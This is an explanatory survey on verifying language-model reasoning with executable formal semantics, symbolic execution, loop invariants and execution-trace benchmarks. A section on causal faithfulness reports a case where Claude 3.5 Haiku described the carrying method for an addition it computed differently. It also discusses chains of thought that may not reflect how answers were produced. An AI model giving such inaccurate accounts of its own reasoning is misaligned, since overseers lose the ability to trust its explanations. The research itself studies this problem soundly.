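# Checking Language-Model Reasoning Against Executable Semantics

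## What is being checked, and against what

A formal semantics is a precise definition of what every construct of a language does. Given a program and its starting values, it determines each step of the program's execution. It is executable when a machine can run programs directly from it. Computer scientists developed such definitions to reason about programming languages and to find mistakes in software. Researchers have since used them to check the reasoning of large language models, which often write out their working before they answer. When that working consists of steps in a language with a formal semantics, a machine can check each step, so nobody has to judge whether the steps sound convincing.

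The central questions are whether developers can get a language model to produce structures that such a machine can check, what a successful check would establish, and where the approach fails. The second question causes most of the confusion, because a successful check is evidence for something quite specific and people can easily read more into it.

### Rules, states and traces

Most programming languages have no formal semantics in their official standard. Rossberg (2025), in *SpecTec has been adopted*, describes the usual standard as a grammar for the syntax plus a lot of prose, some of it ambiguous. WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run, is an exception, because its standard has included a complete formal semantics from the start. In March 2025 its community group voted to write future editions in a notation called SpecTec, from which software generates both the mathematical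 rules and the prose. An interpreter can also run the generated definition, which is one way to find errors in it. The interpreter passes every applicable test in the WebAssembly test suite, but it still relies on an older program to decode and validate its input, so the tests check only execution. While building the tool, Rossberg's group found numerous bugs in the earlier hand-written prose.

The style of definition that matters most here goes back to lecture notes that Gordon Plotkin wrote in 1981. Plotkin (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, the reprinted version, treats a running system as a program plus its data, and describes its behaviour as a series of elementary moves from one such pair to the next. The pair is a configuration, and the usual notation for it is ⟨c, σ⟩. Here c is the fragment of program still to run, and σ (sigma) is the program state, meaning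 the values of all variables at that moment. A small-step semantics is a list of rules, each describing one atomic change to a configuration. The rule for assignment, the instruction that gives a variable a new value, fits on one line:

⟨x := e, σ⟩ → σ[x ↦ v], where v is the value of the expression e in σ

The notation σ[x ↦ v] stands for the state σ with x set to v and everything else unchanged. If n is 3 and s is 0, the instruction s := s + n therefore leads to only one state, in which n and s are both 3.

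A short program will serve as the example throughout. It adds up the whole numbers from 3 down to 1:

```
n := 3;  s := 0
while n > 0 do
    s := s + n
    n := n - 1
```

Running it takes a few more rules, which *Operational Semantics*, a set of course notes from the University of Bristol, sets out for beginners. When two instructions stand in sequence, the first runs until nothing is left of it, and the second then starts from the resulting state. A while loop whose condition is false ends and leaves the state as it was. A while loop whose condition is true unfolds into its body followed by the same loop again. With W as shorthand for the whole loop, one pass looks like this:

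```
   ⟨W,                           [n ↦ 3, s ↦ 0]⟩
→  ⟨s := s + n; n := n - 1; W,   [n ↦ 3, s ↦ 0]⟩
→  ⟨n := n - 1; W,               [n ↦ 3, s ↦ 3]⟩
→  ⟨W,                           [n ↦ 2, s ↦ 3]⟩
```

Two more passes and a final step out of the loop bring the total to ten steps. An execution trace is the sequence of program states in a run, along with the rules applied, if recorded. If we write each state as (n, s) and keep one state per pass, the trace is (3,0), (2,3), (1,5), (0,6). The order of the two assignments matters, because lowering n before adding it to s would give the trace (3,0), (2,2), (1,3), (0,3) and a result of 3 instead of 6.

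How much counts as one step is a choice. In Harvard's *IMP* (2024), a lecture on a very similar language, looking up a variable is a step of its own, and so is each addition and each comparison. One pass through a loop with a single assignment in its body takes eight steps there, against two under the Bristol rules. Plotkin regarded this freedom as part of the method: one picks steps of the right size for the purpose. For this loop a single rule can even cover a whole pass. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Trustworthy Semantics-Based Language Framework via Proof Generation*, define a toy language with only one rule:

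⟨m, n⟩ ⇒ ⟨m − 1, n + m⟩ if m > 0

This is the running example with different variable names. From ⟨m, 0⟩ it always ends at ⟨0, m(m + 1)/2⟩, which for m = 3 is ⟨0, 6⟩.

Checking a trace against such a rule is mechanical. The checker takes two neighbouring states, say (3,0) and (2,3), and matches the first against the left side of the rule, which gives m = 3 and n = 0. It then computes the right side, ⟨2, 3⟩, and compares it with the second state. The trace is a complete run of the program if it starts in the program's initial state, every pair of neighbouring states passes this check, and no rule applies to the last state.

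Chen and colleagues built this kind of checking for K, a framework that generates a programming language's tools from a single definition of the language. According to *K-ESBMC* (2026), these tools include an interpreter and a prover, and people have used K to define C, Java, JavaScript and the Ethereum virtual machine. A small language with assignments, conditionals and loops takes 39 lines to define. K itself has more than 500,000 lines of code, too many to verify in practice, so Chen and colleagues had it produce a formal proof for each run, which they checked with a small independent proof checker. The logic behind these proofs takes 245 lines to state. The proof for a 100-step trace was 1.6 million lines long, and the checker processed it in 5.6 seconds.

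The same arrangement makes the idea attractive for language models. A network with billions of parameters is even harder to inspect line by line than K. If a small checker accepts a trace the network produces, we can trust the trace without trusting the network.

### What a language model does while it writes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector based on the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The network uses the hidden state from the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

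A hidden state and a program state are very different things, and the shared word is unfortunate. The program state (2,3) holds two numbers whose meaning the programmer fixed. In the model that Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained, a hidden state averaged over the layers holds 1,024 numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. Their model writes programs that steer a robot around a grid, and each token of a program is one instruction, such as "move" or "turn left". Slightly simplified, they describe the process in three lines:

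```
hidden state i   =  network(prompt, hidden states 1 to i-1)
token i          =  most likely token, given hidden state i
program state i  =  execute(token i, program state i-1)
```

An ordinary interpreter outside the network computes the third line. This gives two parallel sequences, one of hidden states and one of program states. The hidden states need not carry any information about the program states. To test whether they do, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the hidden states.

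A model's written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is the text it produces before its answer. There is a good argument that this text can help the model compute the answer. The number of layers is the same for every token, so the network performs a fixed number of successive operations before each one, whereas the example loop needs 3 passes from n = 3 and 3,000 passes from n = 3,000. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a model can take as many steps as the problem demands if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. This does not show that a model did so on a particular occasion. For this loop, it could instead have used the formula m(m + 1)/2, which gives the result without any passes.

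### Four claims about one answer

Someone who sees a model print a trace and the answer 6 might conclude any of four things. Answer correctness means that the final answer is right, however the model reached it. Step validity means that the formal semantics or logic permits every step of the written structure. Translation fidelity means that the formal version has the same meaning as the informal problem it came from. Causal faithfulness means that the checked structure corresponds to the computation that produced the answer. The example loop is small enough to show how all four differ.

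Suppose a model asked to run the program writes (3,0), (2,2), (1,5), (0,6). The answer is right, but the trace is invalid because (3,0) can only lead to (2,3), and (2,2) can only lead to (1,4). The single wrong entry therefore breaks two steps, and the second mistake happens to cancel the first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in school geometry. A model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and later uses 13 to add up the perimeter without mentioning a correction. Following the written steps literally would give a different answer from the model's.

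Grading only the final state leaves the trace unchecked. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a program's execution as its final state together with its trace, and tests models on each. The best systems scored about 90% on final states under the ordinary rules, but 35% when they had to follow the rules through a full trace.

Checking that each step is valid can also miss errors. Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers below 3, which is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it writes the example program and runs it correctly, it produces the valid trace (3,0), (2,3), (1,5), (0,6) and the wrong answer, 6. The model mistranslated the question by including 3 in the sum, but every step passes because the checker doesn't receive the English question.

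A wrong translation can still produce a correct answer. If the task is to find the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 3, the same summing program correctly returns 6, because 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 + 2 + 3 happen to be equal. For the whole numbers from 1 to 4, the program returns 10, but the product is 24.

Checking a translation is harder than checking a step, because only one side of the comparison has a formal semantics. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), which deals with mathematical statements, attributes the difficulty to the tacit conventions people use to read ordinary sentences. A request for "the sum of the numbers up to 3" probably includes the 3, but no formal rule settles it. A faithful translation can also be false. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reasoning step that assumes a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then concludes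 that c is greater than a. A faithful translation must preserve this error. If the translator changes the conclusion to "a is greater than c", the checker receives a true statement and can't catch the mistake.

Even a correct trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Suppose the question fits the program, and the model correctly writes (3,0), (2,3), (1,5), (0,6) and answers 6, but the network had already computed 6 before writing the first pair because 1 + 2 + 3 was so common in its training data. The trace would correctly describe how the program runs, but not where the model's answer came from. Barez and colleagues describe a real case from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which is valid and gives 95. Researchers found that the network had actually used a mixture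 of computations, including something close to a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, which the model's explanation left out.

Barez and colleagues require a causally faithful explanation to identify the factors that mattered and describe correctly how they combined to give the answer. It need not record every operation in the network, which would be infeasible. Inspecting the text cannot establish causal faithfulness. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) notes that a consistent chain of steps looks the same whether the model reasoned through it or composed it afterwards. Nwadike and colleagues propose interfering with the steps instead. In the loop, an experimenter could replace (1,5) with (1,7) and let the model continue. A model that relies on its trace should now write (0,8) and answer 8. If it still answers 6, it probably did not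 rely on the trace.

Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. A model that miscalculates the first pass and carries the error forward writes (3,0), (2,2), (1,4), (0,5). The answer is wrong and one step is invalid, but the trace may still accurately record what the model did. Such a record is more useful for finding the fault than a flawless trace that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

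The research literature uses the word "faithfulness" for two of these claims. In work on translating mathematics into formal languages, such as that of Cornish and colleagues or of Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, a faithful output preserves the meaning of its source. Barez and colleagues, like Nwadike and colleagues, use the word for the match between an explanation and the computation behind the answer. Both meanings are relevant when someone translates a model's chain of thought into logic to check it. The formalization can preserve the meaning of every sentence without showing whether those sentences had any part in producing the answer. Calling the first property "translation fidelity" and the second "causal faithfulness" avoids confusing them.

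### What a model could hand to a checker

A written trace is one of several kinds of model output that can be checked. A model can also write a program or a formal proof and leave a machine to run or check it. It can reason in ordinary prose, which software then translates into logic for a solver such as Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together. It can also trace the loop with a symbol in place of the 3, so that one run covers many inputs.

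Other approaches examine the network instead of its text. Researchers can try to use probes to read program states from the network's hidden states, or to extract from its weights (the numbers learned in training) a program that behaves as the network does. They can also treat the trained network as a mathematical function and prove theorems about it directly.

The main uncertainty differs among these options. When a machine runs a program that a model wrote, we know what produced the output, but the program may not fit the problem. A written trace of a given program doesn't depend on translating the problem into code, but the model may not have used the trace. A program extracted from the weights is meant to describe the network's own computation, but it may match the network on the tested inputs and differ on others.

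## How symbolic execution works, and how language models handle the same programs

The trace (3,0), (2,3), (1,5), (0,6) shows what the example program does when n starts at 3, but not when it starts at 4. We could try more numbers, but there would always be others left to try. Symbolic execution instead runs the program on a symbol that stands for every possible input. The software that does this, called an engine, works out which inputs take each path through the program.

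### The loop on a symbol

If the program uses n := N instead of n := 3, where N can be any whole number of at least 0, its state holds expressions instead of numbers, starting with N for n and 0 for s. Assignments are easy to handle: s := s + n gives s the expression 0 + N, and n := n - 1 gives n the expression N − 1. The loop test is harder because whether N > 0 is true depends on N, so the engine follows both branches and records the condition on N for each. The conditions along a path make up its path condition, the formula that an input must satisfy for the program to take that path.

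If the first test is false, N must be 0, and the loop ends with s = 0. If it is true, the engine runs one pass, which leaves N − 1 in n and N in s. The next test then reads N − 1 > 0 and splits the run again. The first four ways out of the loop are:

| Passes | Path condition, given N ≥ 0 | Simplified | Expression for s | Value of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not N > 0 | N = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | N > 0, not N − 1 > 0 | N = 1 | N | 1 |
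| 2 | N > 0, N − 1 > 0, not N − 2 > 0 | N = 2 | 2N − 1 | 3 |
| 3 | N > 0, N − 1 > 0, N − 2 > 0, not N − 3 > 0 | N = 3 | 3N − 3 | 6 |

At each split, the engine sends the path condition to a solver. If no input satisfies it, the path is infeasible and the engine drops it. Suppose the program also raised an error after the loop if n was negative. To reach that error after one pass, an input would need N > 0 and N − 1 < 0. No whole number meets both conditions, so the engine can discard the path without running it.

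The solver can also check claims about the result. To test whether s always ends up as N(N + 1)/2, the engine adds the opposite claim to the path condition. For the two-pass exit, the solver finds that no N satisfies both N = 2 and 2N − 1 ≠ N(N + 1)/2, so the formula is right on this path. If a programmer had swapped the two assignments, the one-pass exit would leave N − 1 in s. The solver would then return N = 1, an input for which the program gives 0 instead of 1.

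This process never finishes, because after k passes the branch that stays in the loop requires N > k, and some N satisfies that however large k is. Li, Meng and Duck (2025) explain in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution* that KLEE, a prominent engine for C programs, has this problem. It treats each iteration as a separate path and needs a fixed limit to stop. With a limit of 1,000 passes, an engine would confirm the formula for every N up to 1,000 but leave larger values unchecked.

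### One invariant for every N

A loop invariant settles all the cases together. It is a statement that is true before and after every pass. For the example loop, a suitable one is:

s + n(n + 1)/2 = N(N + 1)/2, and n ≥ 0

Here s is the sum so far and n(n + 1)/2 is what the loop still has to add, so their total never changes. In the run from 3, the successive totals are 0 + 6, 3 + 3, 5 + 1 and 6 + 0.

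*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard proof rule from Tony Hoare's 1969 logic, which has three conditions. First, the invariant must be true when the loop starts. At that point n is N and s is 0, so both sides of the equation are N(N + 1)/2. Second, each pass through the body must preserve the invariant. The body replaces s with s + n and n with n − 1, so the left side becomes s + n + (n − 1)n/2, which equals its previous value, s + n(n + 1)/2. The body runs only when n > 0, so n stays at 0 or above. Third, the invariant must give the desired result when the loop ends. By then n is not positive, and the invariant says n ≥ 0, so n is 0 and s = N(N + 1)/2.

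The last step fails without n ≥ 0, because the equation alone would allow the loop to end with n = −2, where n(n + 1)/2 is 1 and s is one too small. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a condition like n ≥ 0 a bounding lemma and one like the equation an essential lemma, and points out that proofs often need both.

The rule proves that the result is correct if the loop ends. This loop does end, because n drops by 1 on each pass and cannot go below 0. The proof also assumes whole numbers of any size, so the formula can fail under a semantics that limits their size. In C, where the usual integer type has 32 bits, the sum for N = 65,536 is 2,147,516,416, which is too large for the type, and the C standard leaves the outcome undefined.

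### Getting an engine from a language definition

An engine is only useful if its symbolic runs match what the program does. *Correct and Complete Symbolic Execution for Free* (Voogd, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties. Symbolic execution is correct if every symbolic path describes the real run from every starting state that satisfies its path condition. It is complete if every real run has a symbolic path that describes it. An engine that did not record the second loop test would be incorrect, since it would predict that N = 5 leaves the loop after one pass with s = 5. An engine that omitted the two-pass exit would be incomplete, because no path would describe the run from N = 2.

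An engine can be complete in this sense without finishing. In the example, each N has its path, but no finite search reaches all of them. People who analyse programs also often swap the terms "completeness" and "correctness", using "correctness" for covering every run. Tamil Kumaran, Lööw and Gardner (2027), in *An End-to-End Theory for Compositional Symbolic Execution*, avoid this confusion by naming the properties for their uses. Verification needs over-approximate soundness, meaning the engine misses no real behaviour. Bug-finding needs under-approximate soundness, meaning every bug the engine reports can really happen.

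Developers have often written the symbolic rules separately from the language's semantics and then had to prove that the two agree. Voogd and colleagues derive both from one definition. They write each rule with a placeholder for the state. If the state contains numbers, the assignment rule evaluates the expression and stores a number, and if it contains expressions, the same rule substitutes them and stores a longer expression. Each branching instruction requires two rules, one for when the test is true and one for when it is false. An ordinary run uses whichever rule applies, while a symbolic run follows both, adding the test to one path condition and its negation to the other.

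The proof relies on the fact that we get the same value whether we substitute numbers before or after building a symbolic expression. After one pass, for example, n is N − 1. To evaluate n + 5 when N = 3, we can put in 3 first, giving 2 + 5, or build the expression N − 1 + 5 and then put in 3. Both give 7. Voogd and colleagues show that this agreement holds at every step, so any language defined in their format gets a correct and complete symbolic semantics without a separate proof. They apply the result to a small language with loops and extend it to arrays and random sampling. The result covers only deterministic languages, which excludes programs whose threads can interleave in different orders.

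The K framework uses rewrite rules for the same goal. The toy language of Chen and colleagues has only one rule, which turns ⟨m, n⟩ into ⟨m − 1, n + m⟩ if m > 0. Applying the rule to ⟨N, 0⟩ gives ⟨N − 1, N⟩ and adds N > 0 to the path condition. To cover all inputs, the user gives K's prover a claim, written much like a rule, that the program reaches ⟨0, n + m(m + 1)/2⟩ from any ⟨m, n⟩ with m ≥ 0. If m is 0, the claim is already true. Otherwise, the prover applies the language's rule once and gets ⟨m − 1, n + m⟩. Because it has taken a step with the rule, it may now apply the claim itself to the new pair, which gives ⟨0, n + m + (m − 1)m/2⟩, equal to the claimed result. The claim serves as the invariant. Someone still has to think of it, and researchers have begun to give that task to language-model agents.

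Even when a symbolic execution engine's rules are verified, its results still depend on the solver. Tamil Kumaran and colleagues developed a machine-checked proof that goes further than earlier theories, from the program's specification down to the queries an engine sends to the solver. Their theory relies only on the proof checker, some classical axioms, and the assumption that the solver follows its published standard. Translating queries into the solver's language needs care because division by zero is an error in most programs, but the standard lets a solver give 1/0 any value, such as 42. A careless translation could therefore make an impossible path look possible. The group compared its verified translation with that of Gillian, an existing engine. The verified translation could handle 75% of Gillian's queries. Among the queries that both answered, the results differed in 14 cases,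 all because the two expression languages differ in meaning.

### Where any engine stops

A program with 30 independent if-statements in a row has 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, even without a loop. This growth is called path explosion. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) lists it and slow constraint solving as the main difficulties that KLEE revealed. Engines can merge similar paths or prune infeasible ones, but the number of paths can still grow exponentially.

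Invariants avoid the unrolling, but *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) notes that finding them is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can find a suitable one for every loop. Checking a proposed invariant is easier, though a solver may still run out of time. Wei and colleagues therefore let their verifier return "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive".

Real programs also call code that the engine has no definition for, such as a library without source code or a network connection. Someone must write a model of that code by hand, or the engine must pick concrete values and call the real code, which leaves other values unexplored. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that CrossHair, a Python engine, also needs a declared type for every function argument, which ordinary code often lacks. In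 *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) ran an engine called Soteria on about a million self-contained C files and got roughly 34,000 usable traces. Some files had no interesting branches, but Soteria could not parse others or reached its limits on exploring paths.

### Models that guess and solvers that check

A language model does not have these limits. It reads the program once, as text, and produces an answer even if the program calls an unknown library or contains an unbounded loop. However, it keeps no path condition unless it writes one down, and its answer is not guaranteed to agree with the semantics. It can recognise a familiar pattern, such as a loop that adds up numbers, and suggest a formula for the result in a few tokens.

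This makes models well suited to working with a solver. Wei and colleagues asked models for one invariant per program, then had the verifier check separately whether the invariant is true and whether the desired result follows from assuming it. The system reports a proof only if both checks succeed, so a bad guess cannot produce a false proof. A true invariant can still be useless. In one of their examples, the task is to show that x never equals 700. The invariant x > 0 is true but doesn't help, whereas "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" proves the result because 700 leaves remainder 0.

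GPT-5.2 performed best of nine models on 866 tasks from SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification software. The verifier confirmed 710 of its invariants, but these helped the verifier solve only 21 tasks that it couldn't solve alone with a limit of 60 seconds per task, and only one with a limit of 500 seconds. The models mostly found invariants for programs that conventional software could already handle, and their main benefit was speed.

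Fan and colleagues got better results by asking the models only for small fragments such as n ≥ 0. Their system combines these fragments by search and uses the solver's counterexamples to guide the next attempt. It solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic and 47 of 50 with nonlinear arithmetic, at least 86 and 27 more, respectively, than the systems without language models in the comparison. These results don't contradict those of Wei and colleagues, who measured gains over a verifier that won many SV-COMP categories, on programs averaging 52 lines. Most of the linear problems in Fan and colleagues' study came from a collection whose programs average 18 lines.

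### Models in the solver's place

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could do the solver's job. They took 210 Python solutions to problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and recorded the path each program took on the examples in the problem description. The resulting 509 paths averaged 233 statements and 103 branch decisions. They gave a model a path and asked it for an input that would make the program follow that path. They then ran the program on the model's input and counted a success only if the program followed the entire path.

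Of the 14 models tested, o4-mini did best, succeeding on 65.6% of paths. GPT-4.1 did best among the models that don't write out long reasoning before answering, succeeding on 46.8%. The two kinds of model did about equally well on paths with fewer than 10 branches, and most scores fell below 40% on paths with more than 50. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

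The prompts also helped the models a lot by stating the result of each test and which iteration of a loop was running. Without the iteration counts, o4-mini's score dropped to 50.3%. When the researchers also removed the test results, it fell to 20.0%, and no model reached 25%. These drops suggest that the models weren't mainly recalling LeetCode's example inputs, which they may have seen in training. If they had been, removing this information should have lowered their scores much less.

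In a second experiment, language models had to decide whether any input could follow a given path through a program, which is the basic question a solver answers. The dataset held 2,010 paths through 120 programs. Of these, 1,445 ran into a division by zero, and the rest were either feasible or infeasible. Qwen3-235B classified 82.9% of the paths correctly, but none of the other 13 models beat the 71.9% that always answering "division by zero" would have scored. Even Qwen3-235B recognised only 6.6% of the infeasible paths.

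The models that write long reasoning made the opposite mistake and called far too many paths infeasible. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 found the division by zero, kept reasoning, and abandoned the right answer. Its accuracy was 46.8% when its reasoning was shorter than 3,000 tokens and 26.5% when it was longer, and the pattern held among paths of similar length. The dataset's labels may explain part of the excess of infeasible answers, since a path that continues past a crash is, strictly speaking, infeasible, but the dataset labels it as division by zero. The labels can't explain all of it, because in a separate test with only feasible and infeasible paths, DeepSeek-R1 accepted only 27.7% of the feasible ones.

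Language models did better on code that symbolic execution engines could not run. One evaluation used 255 functions from real Python projects, which CrossHair and another Python engine could not handle. The existing tests ran 81.1% of the lines. Adding tests that o4-mini wrote from a list of paths raised this to 86.5%, although tests it wrote without the list raised it to 85.9%. The models' main obstacle was writing tests that worked, more than reasoning about paths, as only 53.7% of o4-mini's tests ran successfully.

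### Splitting the program first

If models fail on long paths, one remedy is to give them shorter programs. Li and colleagues built AutoExe, which divides a program's paths into groups by which statements they include. The example loop has two groups: paths that skip the body and paths that run it at least once. The number of groups is always finite, so the division ends even when the loop could run forever. For each group, AutoExe deletes the code that doesn't affect the property in question and prompts a model to judge whether the property holds for what remains. No one has to supply an invariant, but the model has to judge the whole loop by itself.

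Li and colleagues compared this split with giving the same models the whole program. The split raised the average accuracy of seven models from 86.4% to 91.1% on 85 Python programs with properties in plain English, and from 65.9% to 72.4% on 31 Python and C programs with handwritten properties. However, Gemma3-27B did worse with the split on both sets. One program that rounds a number shows why splitting can help. GPT-4o mini wrongly concluded from the full code that rounding never increases the size of a number. When it was given only the branch for positive numbers ending in .5, it correctly concluded that rounding increases all of them.

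The difference was larger on five known bugs in the X11 desktop software, a codebase of about 244,000 lines. Two small models each found three of the bugs when given the reduced code, one when given the relevant functions, and none when given the full files. The test was generous because the researchers built each property from the known crash, so the models didn't have to work out what to look for. It also didn't measure false alarms.

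### Training a model on symbolic traces

Bayer and colleagues tried to transfer some of the engine's knowledge to the model. They first built a test of 500 C tasks from SV-COMP, in which a model must decide whether a program has a certain property, such as always terminating or never accessing memory it shouldn't. Half the programs had the property and half violated it. With optional extended reasoning switched off, all 14 models recognised at least 84% of the programs that had the property. They caught between 38.7% and 92.0% of the violations, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught the most. Models missed many more violations in longer programs. Qwen3-32B caught 90.0% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines.

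One task closely resembles the example loop. It subtracts 2 from an unsigned integer x, a type that can't hold negative numbers, until x is 0. If x is odd, subtracting 2 from 1 wraps around to the largest value the type can hold, which is also odd, so the loop never ends. Mistral Large 3 described the wraparound but still concluded that x must eventually reach 0. In 44% of 1,069 missed violations, the model overlooked the input that triggers the bug, and in 27% it identified the bug and then explained it away. Claude Opus 4.7 classified the misses, so these percentages are approximate.

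The group then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 3,208 Soteria traces in which the engine had proved that every feasible input leads to a bug. Training took about ten minutes on eight GPUs:

| Qwen3-8B | Violations caught | Sound programs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 90.7% |
| With extended reasoning | 48.0% | 85.4% |
| Trained on traces | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Trained, with extended reasoning | 67.3% | 78.0% |

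Training alone mostly made the model more likely to report bugs. It caught more violations but rejected more sound programs, and the average of the two scores fell from about 70% to 68%. Only training combined with extended reasoning raised the average, to 72.7%. The traces seem to matter, because training on the same C files without them lowered the share of violations caught to 40.2%. Training on all 34,495 traces, most of which showed no proven bug, also lowered that share. The model also improved on properties that Soteria doesn't check. It caught 94.5% of programs that fail to terminate, up from 78.5%, but smaller gains on two other such properties could have been chance.

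The model still missed more than half of the memory violations, and its accuracy still fell as programs got longer. It also reached its output limit before giving a verdict on 13.4% of tasks, up from 1.6% originally, and those count as errors. Among the tasks it did answer, it recognised 90.8% of sound programs, about the same as before, and caught 77.1% of violations, which suggests that its judgement improved. However, tripling the output limit raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points. The study graded only the verdicts, so it did not test whether the reasoning steps were valid.

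### Coverage, exactness and the source of the guarantee

An engine that stops early can still report which inputs it covered. In the example with a limit of 1,000 passes, its path conditions cover exactly the values of N from 0 to 1,000. A model's verdict that a property holds applies to all inputs, but it includes no record of which ones the model considered. The overlooked inputs in the C study show how far such a verdict can extend beyond the inputs considered.

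Exactness matters because a small error rate per branch compounds over a long path. If every path in the Python study had the average 103 branches and errors were independent, a success rate of 65.6% would mean that the model got each branch right about 99.6% of the time. At that rate, it would correctly follow fewer than 2% of paths with 1,000 branches. An engine that applies its rules correctly doesn't accumulate errors this way, although it may run out of time.

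The engine's guarantee depends on a proof that its symbolic rules match the language's semantics, and it assumes that the solver and the code implementing the rules are correct. The evidence for a model's verdict is its success rate on test programs, which may not carry over to longer or more unusual programs. When a model only proposes an invariant, the solver checks it for every state, so a wrong guess just wastes time. In AutoExe, the model replaces the solver, so one wrong verdict can make the final answer wrong.

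## Whether models follow stated execution rules or learned habits

A model can correctly predict how a program will run either by applying the language's rules at each step or by reproducing what the many similar programs in its training data usually do. In a familiar language such as Python, both methods give the same trace, so researchers have to change the rules to tell them apart.

### A model trained on Python runs

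Language models mostly learn about code from its text. In September 2025, Meta released Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters that also learned from records of programs running. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes how the team traced more than 120 million Python functions, along with competition programs and the tests of real software projects. The traces record the local variables each time a new line is about to run.

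During training, the model saw a program followed by its trace and learned to predict the trace. At each step it predicts the values of the variables and the line that runs next. Two dots stand for a value that hasn't changed. Slightly simplified, the first pass of the example loop looks like this:

```
n = 3,   s = 0     next line:  s = s + n
n = ..,  s = 3     next line:  n = n - 1
n = 2,   s = ..    next line:  while n > 0:
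```

The format names lines of code instead of semantic rules, and it leaves out global variables and anything the program does outside itself.

The team tested the model on CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, by having it predict what each function returns for a given input. The model was right 88% of the time when it first wrote a full trace and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary prose, which took more than twice as many tokens. When it had to answer immediately, it scored 58% in the trace format and 67% in the ordinary one, so writing out the intermediate steps helped a lot.

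Prose took the lead only in the last stage of training, which rewarded the model for solving coding and mathematics problems correctly. Before that stage, full traces scored 87% and prose 83%.

Training on traces taught the model to predict what code does, but there is less evidence that it helped the model write code. In a trial with smaller models, adding Python traces to the training data raised the CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of real software issues the models could fix stayed at about 18%.

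### Where the traces go wrong

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, February 2026) examined the model's failures. Some traces ran out of space because the model writes a new state after every line, but this affected under 1% of the tests on CRUXEval. Wrong answers were more common, and 73% of them involved functions that return strings, although strings made up only 46% of the outputs.

To find out why, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. The model correctly ran all 70 chains of five functions on numbers, lists and other non-string data. With string functions, it scored 75% on chains of two and 25% on chains of five. It ran the same string functions correctly about 95% of the time individually, so if its errors were independent, it would have scored about 79% on chains of five.

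Rahmani attributes the errors to how models divide text into tokens. The separator "-." is a single token by itself, but inside "a-.-.b" the same characters end up in different tokens, so a model asked to split the text at that separator has no matching token to find. This explanation fits the errors, but confirming it would require a comparison with a model that reads individual characters.

Long runs failed for another reason. The model was mostly losing its place in the program, not miscalculating the variables' values. Rahmani tested it on programs in which every line shuffles the values of five variables, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. Usually it had written the wrong next line, which made every later state wrong as well. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, so that the model had to predict only the values, it still scored 90% on 128-line programs. A checker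 must therefore compare each line of the trace with the program. If it only tests whether the new values follow from the line the model wrote, it can accept a trace that doesn't follow the program.

### Jumping over steps

Programmers usually use a debugger rather than read a complete trace. A debugger runs a program up to a chosen line and shows the variables there. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate this tool. Given a command such as "step over this function call" or "run until this line", the model predicts the state the program would reach.

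A model can also work backwards from a state to an earlier one that could have led to it. Often several earlier states are possible. If we know only that s is 3 after s := s + n, the earlier values of s and n could have been 0 and 3, or 1 and 2. On CRUXEval, the researchers therefore ran each function on the input the model proposed and accepted any input that gave the right output.

The best version was Code World Model with further training on debugger data. In March 2026 it predicted 77.9% of CRUXEval outputs in one jump to the end of the function, up from 58.1% for the original model. Its accuracy rose to 83.2% when the prompt included the line that returns the result. It also found a suitable input for 66.5% of the functions. Accuracy fell as the jumps skipped more of the run, and most errors were in the values of variables rather than in the line reached.

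A jump also leaves less to check because it produces no intermediate states. A checker can only run the program and compare the end result with the predicted one. Beck and colleagues want neural debuggers partly for code that nobody can run, such as incomplete programs, and for that code even this comparison is impossible.

### Changing the meaning of the symbols

Thimmaiah and colleagues built the benchmark PLSemanticsBench to test whether models follow stated execution rules or learned habits. It uses a small C-like language with integer variables, conditionals and loops. The prompt contains the language's grammar, its complete semantics, a worked example and a program for the model to run.

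The semantics comes in two versions. The small-step version has 78 rules and the K version has 36, because K handles many intermediate steps automatically. Addition, for example, needs one rule in K but three in the small-step version: one to evaluate the left side, one to evaluate the right side and one to add the results.

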